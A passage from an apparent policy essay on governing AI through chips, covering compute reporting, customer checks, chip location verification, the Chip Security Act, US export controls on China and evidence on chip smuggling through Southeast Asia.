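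The last premise, concentration, describes the chip industry rather than compute itself. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips finer than 14 nanometres, while anyone with a laptop can write an algorithm. If China or anyone else builds a rival to TSMC and ASML, the premise will fail and exclusion will become much harder. Compute's physical properties would remain, because a Chinese-made cluster needs as much electricity as an American one.

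### What a government could do with the lever

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (Sastry et al., 2024) describes three uses of chip governance. One is *visibility*, or knowing who is building what. A government that knows where the large clusters are and who rents them knows which developers could train a frontier model this year. It learns little about the model itself this way, but it can ask those developers about it.

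*Allocation* means directing compute towards chosen purposes. The United States has a pilot scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, that gives researchers access to public compute. A government could reserve such compute for work on clean energy or defences against AI misuse. More ambitiously, Heim and colleagues suggest that one government, or several together, could buy a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it to influence the overall pace of AI progress.

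*Enforcement* means stopping a project that breaks the rules. The simplest way is for a cloud company to close the project's account. Two other ideas, which nobody has built, would put the limit into the hardware. An exporter could sell chips that connect at high speed with only a small number of others, so the buyer could run AI on them but not join thousands together for a frontier training run. The hardware could also require several parties to approve a large run cryptographically before it starts, much as American nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

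A closed account and a cryptographic start switch are not equally ready for use. Ansari's review usefully grades 20 such mechanisms by readiness. *Currently deployable* mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems. *Near-term* ones need engineering work but no new science, those graded *requires R&D* are plausible but have no working prototype, and *speculative* ones are only concepts.

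### Reporting and customer checks

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the main American precedent for compulsory reporting. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, more than anyone had used at the time. Cloud companies had to report clusters with fast internal networks that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the training threshold in about 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari rates reporting as currently deployable and treats the order as evidence that officials can run such a scheme, although nobody learned how it would handle a company determined to lie.

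Billing records offer a partial check on false reports of compute. Cloud companies already record the type of chip, the hours of use, the power drawn and the network traffic, because they need this to send invoices and catch fraud. Ansari rates these records as currently deployable too. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 57 million chip-hours at the Commission's average speed, so if a developer reported a third of that compute, its invoices would show about three times the chip-hours its report implied. But the records don't cover companies that train in their own data centres, and no provider sees what a customer rents elsewhere.

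Under *know-your-customer* checks, an idea from banking, a provider would verify a large customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose before renting out chips. In one design that Ansari describes, the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises an alert at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, an alert at one tenth would come after about 5.7 million chip-hours, well before the run was complete.

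A provider can easily verify one customer, but a customer it refuses can go to another provider or divide the work among several. Ansari therefore rates the checks as near-term rather than deployable now. An alert system of this kind would need competing providers to pool their totals.

Customer checks are nonetheless arriving through the supply of chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed an American licence to supply more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million points on the US government's scale of processing performance, or about 760 H100 chips. To comply, data centres must find out who their customers are. Faisal also relays a report in The Information that Nvidia now asks *neoclouds*, the newer cloud companies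 that buy AI chips to rent them out, for customer lists before allocating them any chips. Nvidia has not published this requirement. Because chips are scarce, it also has a commercial interest in knowing where demand comes from.

### Where is the chip?

Knowing a customer's name is of little use if the chips have been moved elsewhere. Location verification is meant to detect such moves. Satellite positioning signals are weak inside a data centre and fairly easy to fake, so most proposals use timed messages instead.

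A *landmark* server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, and the message has to go both ways. Therefore:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away, half the distance light travels in that time (300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2). The true distance is shorter, because signals in optical fibre move at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours and the chip takes time to sign the reply.

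Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore, well short of mainland China. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the network may just have been slow, but the chip could also be in Shenzhen, which is within the possible 3,000 km. A working system therefore needs landmarks fairly close to the chips, which is why Ansari's review cites a figure of several dozen servers worldwide.

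An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Delay can make a chip in Malaysia look as if it might be in China, but it can't make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia. To fake that, someone would have to extract the chip's key and have a computer in Malaysia answer on its behalf, so the scheme's security depends on how well the hardware protects the key. Owners can also switch a chip off or disconnect it. The missing replies may be suspicious, but an inspector would have to visit to establish the reason for them.

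Estimates of cost and value have become more cautious. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only system would cost under a million dollars to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It concludes that location checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET recommends a central system of timed signals backed by physical inspections, with an independent body running the servers so that companies with something to hide do not check themselves.

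Ansari rated the software version near-term in April 2026, and within months a product was doing something close to it. Nvidia had announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool against smuggling, but gave no start date, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool estimates location from server data and signal delays. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), which is only about as many as the single training run in the earlier example. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which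 is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighboring warehouses apart.

### What is the chip computing?

Even a chip that is where it should be may be used for something it shouldn't. The least intrusive way to check is to infer its use from outside signs such as power use and internet traffic. Training keeps thousands of chips busy at high power for weeks and mostly uses data stored on site, while a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic. Ansari reports that software trained on such patterns has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

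Software that is right 95% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms when AI training jobs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software is 95% accurate on both kinds. It finds 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in six is correct. The reported results also come from users who weren't trying to hide anything, and no one has systematically tested the software on users who are. Ansari therefore rates the method deployable with cooperative customers and near-term against evasive ones.

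Stronger checks would let a developer prove a claim about a training run without handing over the model. One approach uses a sealed area of the chip, a *trusted execution environment*, which even the chip's owner can't read. The sealed area could issue a signed statement that a run stayed below some amount of compute, or that the developer carried out a safety test. Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but Ansari found that it worked for only one chip at a time, and a frontier run needs thousands.

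Another approach is for the developer to save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector picks an interval, repeats the training from the copy at its start and checks that the result matches the next copy. A developer who had secretly trained on something else would find it hard to produce copies and records that are consistent with each other. No version of this method is yet both efficient and provably secure.

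The most ambitious idea is a tamper-proof meter on every chip. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would count operations and stop the chip when its allowance ran out. Together they would take up only half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The obstacle is how long the project would take. Estimates in Ansari's review put development at 18 months to four years and the spread of the new chips at four more years, so a project that starts in 2026 would finish in about 2032 to 2034. By then the supply chain may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the meter.

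| Tool | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | In use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Currently deployable | EU duty in force; US order revoked |
| Cloud usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Routine, for commercial purposes |
| Know-your-customer checks | Near-term | Partly, through US licensing and Nvidia's allocation |
| Location by timed signals, in software | Near-term | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence |
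| Recognising training from outside | Deployable with cooperative customers | Tested on research data |
| Signed statements about a training run | Requires R&D | Sealed area on the H100, for single chips |
| Tamper-proof meter on the chip | Requires R&D | H100 has counters, but for debugging |

The meter can be useful even if it can't withstand every attack. Ansari distinguishes companies evading a rule, which mostly attack software, from states with laboratories that can take a chip apart. Even a state could hardly do that to thousands of chips one by one. A realistic aim, borrowed from nuclear inspections, is for tampering to leave traces an inspector can find. A backdoor inserted at the factory would be worse because it would be in every chip in the production run.

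### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, US law did not yet require exporters of AI chips to track them after sale, but Congress was close to changing that. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the bill would require "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

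The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July senators moved to attach it, with two other export bills, to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. It runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had yet to vote on the bill, but it was likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

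It is less certain how much tracking the Act would bring. The March version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement, so a law signed in December 2026 might change nothing before December 2027. The department could also choose between timed signals, company declarations and inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, points out a weakness in the inspections. The text allows "periodic" audits, and a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips back in time. Nuclear inspectors give little notice for this reason. CSET also favours letting companies choose their method, but for a trial period, after which the government could require whatever worked.

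The chip industry has sent mixed signals about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Foster has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing, though Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement less than three weeks later, which makes his account easier to believe.

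### Cheaper, scattered and small

All these tools depend on the premises, and technical change has been weakening some of them. The first weakens as training needs less compute. A fiftyfold reduction, like the one Mertens and colleagues measured, would cut the run that needed 118,000 chips to about 2,400, which fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. Developers can also shift compute from training to answering queries, where nobody counts it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design but only 10^24 in another that works longer on each answer. Rules that count only training compute would miss the second model.

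Heim and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that its force depends on whether relative or absolute ability matters. Efficiency gains bring any given ability within reach of more people, but the leaders have the same gains and more chips to use them on. As long as more compute still produces better models, the most capable ones will come from a few developers with large clusters. This seems right, and it is enough for a government that wants to monitor the most capable models. It helps less if a government fears one particular ability, because models trained with less compute soon acquire it too.

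Spreading training across distant sites could make it harder to detect. In ordinary training the chips exchange updates after every small step, so they need very fast links and usually sit close together. Newer methods let each site train on its own for a while before the sites combine their results. The sites training one model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the Grok 4 estimate, so these experiments are still far from the frontier. But Ansari thinks that if the methods keep improving, frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade.

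A developer could also split a training run to stay under a reporting threshold, as money launderers split deposits. The language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which in theory could be divided among various providers as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Unless the providers compared records, each would see only a small customer.

Spreading chips across many sites makes them harder to spot but doesn't reduce their number. A developer who split 118,000 chips among 100 locations would have about 1,200 in each, too few to stand out on a satellite image, but would still have to buy or rent them all from a concentrated industry. Distributed training is therefore a stronger objection to watching buildings than to tracking sales, and it makes a chip registry more valuable. The sceptic Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites, regards AI compute as "just distributed computing", which nobody could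 govern without controlling computing infrastructure as a whole. That would follow if frontier training could run on any collection of ordinary computers, but so far it can't.

Controls on chips miss small models altogether. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, and its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A specialised model with dangerous uses in biology might need no more. Lowering the thresholds to catch it would also catch many harmless academic and commercial projects of the same size. Running a small model takes even less compute. At four bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop, so no cloud company would see it being used.

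Defenders can fairly answer that one laptop runs one small model slowly. Someone who wants thousands of capable agents working around the clock needs a data centre, and usually has to rent space from a provider that keeps records. Monitoring chips can therefore still reveal large-scale use when it no longer reveals training. Customer checks are harder here, though, because the work arrives as millions of small automated requests instead of one long booking. The 2024 paper concedes that compute controls are poorly suited to a lone user with a small model. It recommends them for risks from a small number of compute-intensive models, and other tools for the rest.

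### Privacy and power

Some of these tools intrude on privacy much more than others. The location of a chip in a data centre reveals almost nothing about any person. Under the Chip Security Act, companies would also keep the location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. Know-your-customer checks would barely affect ordinary consumers if they applied only to those who rent chips in bulk. Checks on what a chip is computing are more intrusive, because they could expose the work of a hospital or a rival company. The sealed-area methods could reduce this risk, but they don't yet work at scale, so a government in a hurry would be tempted to use more intrusive ones.

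Concentration of power is probably the more serious drawback. A registry of every advanced chip would help well-meaning regulators look for danger, but a corrupt regulator could use it to identify opponents to cut off. Established AI companies could lobby for rules that keep newcomers away from compute. Countries without large data centres would have little say in how chips are governed, because they have little compute to grant or withhold.

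These worries grow with *remote disablement*, in which a chip slows down or stops unless some authority keeps renewing its licence. Ansari says it needs more technical research and rates it as politically speculative, because few states would accept a foreign off-switch in their infrastructure. China's reaction to a rumour suggests as much. In 2025 its cyber regulator called in Nvidia over claims that the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could report its location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator attributed the claims to unnamed American experts. Some designers propose requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve any shutdown, which would make abuse by one of them harder, but nobody has worked out in detail which governments would belong to the group.

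## What chip export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, the longest real test of governing AI through chips. An *export control* requires a licence to send certain goods to certain buyers. For sales of the best chips to Chinese buyers, the usual policy has been a *presumption of denial*, under which officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives a strong reason to grant it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the purpose is to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, whether military or civilian.

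### Four years of tightening and loosening

The October 2022 rule covered chips and the machines that make them. It caught chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as the banned versions but had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links and set a limit on calculation alone. Its measure is *total processing performance*, or TPP:

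TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, for the Chinese market. The 2023 update also extended the controls on chipmaking machines to 21 more countries under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes another round of controls in December 2024.

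In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put chip sales to nearly the whole world under a tiered licensing system. Small orders could have gone to almost any country not under an arms embargo. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies from the United States and certain allies could have obtained a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, while other companies would have needed one for each location. The rule also covered the parameters of some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, so for a year and a half exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

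Policy on sales to China itself changed three times in 2025. The administration banned the H20 in April and allowed it again in July. In December it announced that it would permit Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which are far more powerful than the H20. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same processing performance, so its TPP is more than six times the H20's. In January, a final rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved both chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

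*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the new policy's conditions. Shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half of that chip's American sales, exporters must certify that their Chinese customers check who uses the chips, and the US Treasury collects a 25% tariff. David Sacks, the White House adviser behind the change, argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS doubted that anyone could verify the certifications, because buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China and the likeliest buyers have documented relationships with the Chinese military.

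The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also suspended a rule meant to stop blacklisted firms from buying through affiliates. It issued the rule in September 2025, suspended it for a year that November, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

China has therefore never faced a complete ban for long. Its developers could legally buy H800s for much of 2023 and H20s for most of the time after that, and since January 2026 they have been able to apply for H200s through American exporters.

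### Renting what they could not buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it was. Quartz (2026) reported that this requirement dated from November 2023. It did not cover a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, which could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

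By autumn this was happening on a large scale. A Wall Street Journal investigation, relayed in Parekh (2026), *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh replies that most of what the newspaper described was a system the US government had chosen. That seems fair about renting, given the 2009 opinion, but it doesn't excuse anyone who shipped the chips on to China.

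The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. An interim final rule applies at once, and the public can comment afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

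The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the sender knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It does not tax or license the rental of that compute. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s, and data centres that share work over a network are counted together. The rule also covers a centre that bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones. Centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rental arrangements open to challenge.

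Within a limit of 760 chips, a Chinese developer could still train a model with as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which matched a leading American model in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At the average speed used earlier, 760 chips would perform about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, so the training would take about six months. The developer could not train a model several times larger, and it would have little compute left for experiments or customers.

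The second part of the rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers and users with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Under this requirement, Microsoft could therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian-owned competitor would have to apply for one.

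The third part concerns *foundries*, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. If a foundry uses a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer to make a logic chip, American rules presume that the chip is an advanced AI chip and needs a licence. There used to be three ways to rebut this. The designer could be one that the US government had approved, the foundry could verify the chip itself, or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. (A packaging company mounts the bare silicon and connects it to the outside world.)

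Designers with headquarters or a parent in China, Russia, certain other countries of concern or the five newly added countries now have only one route left, which is approval by the US government. According to a South Korean trade newspaper (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*), the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, ordering a design split into pieces below the transistor limit, and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, and the newspaper expects them to lose orders from small designers who have done nothing wrong.

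Export law still has a large gap because it applies only once a chip leaves the United States. A Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in Texas and use it from Beijing, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

### How many chips got through

SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. An H100 uses about twice its rated 700 watts once the rest of the server and the cooling are included. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million H100s, nine times as many as the Grok 4 training run would have needed. Newer chips each draw more power, so the actual number of chips could be lower, but they also do more computation per watt.

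Nanos and colleagues count the chips exported from the countries that make and assemble them, then subtract the chips they can find in data centres outside China. For years, the first number has been much larger. Most of the underlying data is available only to paying SemiAnalysis subscribers, but the firm has published a check based on trade statistics.

The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, because Taiwan records where a shipment goes first and China records where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figure. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues look at prices. Servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000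 on average, and the price rose steeply in 2026. A server with eight leading Nvidia chips costs about as much, while an ordinary server costs a small fraction of that.

They find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that is about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips, which would draw between 0.3 and 0.5 gigawatts. The public statistics therefore support perhaps a quarter of the headline figure of 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on earlier years and on data that outsiders can't check. Nanos and colleagues think the largest source is re-export from the United States, and they don't count chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers remotely. The total might be well below 1.5 gigawatts, but it is very unlikely to be small, and even 220,000 chips would be a serious leak.

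The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. Johnson cites press reports that put its dealings with Nvidia at $12 billion. At $50,000 a chip, that would buy 240,000 chips, more than 300 times the new rental limit. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026).

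On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that can't buy American technology without a licence (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It added six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time, and will presume denial of licences for all seven. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not allege that any had taken place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Several of the six companies belong to Megaspeed, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had to list them by name because its rule on affiliates is suspended, so a new subsidiary would not be on the list automatically.

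The timing of Megaspeed's listing is better evidence of how enforcement works than the listing itself. Megaspeed was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. Rhodium Group relays reports that Commerce paused its inquiry into the company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the listing then stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it. Commerce acted only after leaks about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive led Huang to resign. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang hours before the listing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

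If the reports are right, they show a weakness in the argument from concentration. A small agency can easily supervise a supply chain with a dozen important firms, but each of those firms is also large enough that the agency will listen to its lobbying.

The November measures do seem to have alarmed companies in the chip trade. Nanos and colleagues cite Korean press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. It is too early to know whether the effect will last once the companies get licences or find other routes.

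### Two forecasts of the compute gap

In a December analysis, Rhodium Group projected how the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, would change under two policy scenarios. In the transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the largest American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the rules on renting and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200s. Both scenarios assume that the government closes the unregulated routes to compute, which Rhodium considers necessary for any coherent policy.

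Under the transactional approach, the gap peaks at 7-fold in 2027 and then shrinks. Strict enforcement raises the 2027 gap from 6-fold to 12-fold. After 2027, the outcome depends heavily on how many chips China can make.

| US compute as a multiple of Chinese firms' compute in 2030 | China expands chip output slowly | China expands chip output quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 | 3 |
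| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

If the American lead grew from 6-fold to 12-fold while the American total stayed about the same, Chinese firms would have half as much compute in 2027. Rhodium's estimate therefore implies that renting, smuggling and licensed H200s would otherwise supply about half of China's compute that year. This estimate is separate from SemiAnalysis's and covers more channels, and it too suggests that leakage and licensed sales together matter about as much as all of China's other sources of compute.

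A compute gap can be roughly converted into a lead in time. If the training compute of leading models keeps growing about tenfold every 20 months, doubling the gap adds about six months to the lead. By the same arithmetic, strict enforcement would add four to eleven months to the American lead in 2030. These figures give only a rough scale and are probably too high, because followers have stayed closer to the leaders than their compute would suggest.

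Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence within the White House will keep the government from committing to either. Its forecast depends on supply, prices and politics four years ahead, so the exact multiples are very uncertain. The pattern in the table is more useful, especially for judging the claim that controls are self-defeating.

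Three bills in Congress would push policy towards strict enforcement. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block any licence for chips like the H200, forbid selling China anything stronger, and cancel existing licences. It would also ban new chips designed to fit just below the limit, as the H20 was. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The power to block licences may have limited effect, because a president can veto a resolution to block one. Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions under the arms-sales law on which the bill is modelled, and none has stopped a sale. The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly bring rented compute under export law. The MATCH Act would press allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines.

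### Do controls build up the rival?

Supporters of controls expect them to delay China's progress. In July 2025 CNAS said the gap in AI capability between the United States and China should widen as controls took hold, because the country with more compute can train better models, run more experiments and serve more users, and each of these helps with the others. Opponents reply that companies cut off from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve its chips, leaving the United States with a stronger competitor and without those customers. In Asia Society's summary, opponents warn that broad restrictions could speed up Chinese self-reliance, split international research networks and weaken American firms without measurably improving security.

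China's chip production so far supports the first camp. According to Feith, a supporter of controls writing for the Hudson Institute, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released three months before he wrote, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A developer can partly make up for weak chips by buying more of them and paying for the electricity, but China is also short of chips. Estimates cited by Khawam put its factories' 2026 output at the equivalent of around 450,000 H200s. If SemiAnalysis is right, the restricted chips already in China equal about two years of that output.

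The shortage of chipmaking machines is a large part of the reason. Chinese chipmakers can't buy the most advanced lithography equipment, and more orders from Alibaba won't change that. The self-reliance argument has some merit, because extra revenue helps Huawei hire engineers and improve its software, but this only slowly eases a limit that controls on machines keep in place. The argument would be stronger against a policy of controlling chips alone.

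If opponents are completely right that strict enforcement makes China expand its chip output quickly and generous sales keep the expansion slow, Rhodium's table gives the United States a 5-fold lead in 2030 under either policy. In every other combination of expansion speeds, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead than generous sales do. On these figures, China's move towards self-reliance could cancel the benefit of controls by 2030, but it couldn't make them counterproductive by then. It could still matter after 2030, because a China with a large chip industry of its own would be beyond the reach of later American restrictions, unlike one that still depended on Nvidia.

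The best argument for selling chips to China, that sales would hold back its own chip industry, assumes that Beijing would accept dependence, and its behaviour suggests it would not. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it, citing security. When Washington approved the H200, Chinese officials called emergency meetings and told the big technology companies to pause their orders. They later gave conditional approvals that reportedly required companies to buy Chinese chips as well. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media in January 2026 that imports would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently. Because Beijing is limiting imports to protect its own chip industry, it is unlikely to let that industry decline now that Nvidia is selling again.

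Some analysts read the pause as bargaining rather than refusal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "almost certainly a negotiating tactic," because any American chips would relieve a severe shortage. Both readings can be true, since Beijing may want the best chips now and also want to stop needing them later. In that case, controls would affect how much compute China has in the meantime more than whether it tries to become independent. China was also trying to develop its own chips before the controls, and the state set up its main chip investment fund in 2014. But Washington's policy changes in 2025 must have strengthened the case for not relying on American suppliers.

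Chinese developers complain mostly about a shortage of compute. At a meeting hosted by Tsinghua University in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20% at most, mainly because of this shortage. Another Chinese scientist thought that the gap with the United States "might even be widening". Both remarks reached Congress through Matt Pottinger, a former White House official who favours strict controls and presumably chose remarks that supported his case. The speakers may also have hoped to persuade Beijing to let in more foreign chips. Even so, they probably wouldn't complain about compute if the controls had no effect.

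DeepSeek trained the model underneath R1, the usual counterexample, on about 2,000 H800s, the chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy the 2022 rule and that BIS banned a year later. The Cipher Brief cites R1 as evidence that restrictions encourage efficiency, since DeepSeek built it without the most advanced chips. But the H800 was nearly as good as the chips restricted at the time, so we can't infer from R1 what the same talented team would have done with Huawei's chips.

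The prediction that CNAS made in 2025 has fared less well, as the lag of Chinese models has not clearly widened. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Rhodium report, rates the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but puts China level in AI models. Leakage and copying are possible explanations. The controls may also have kept the lag from disappearing. No one knows how China would have done with free access to Nvidia chips from 2022 onwards, so the record can't settle how much of the American lead is due to the controls. It also doesn't show that well-enforced controls would fail, because nobody has yet enforced them well.

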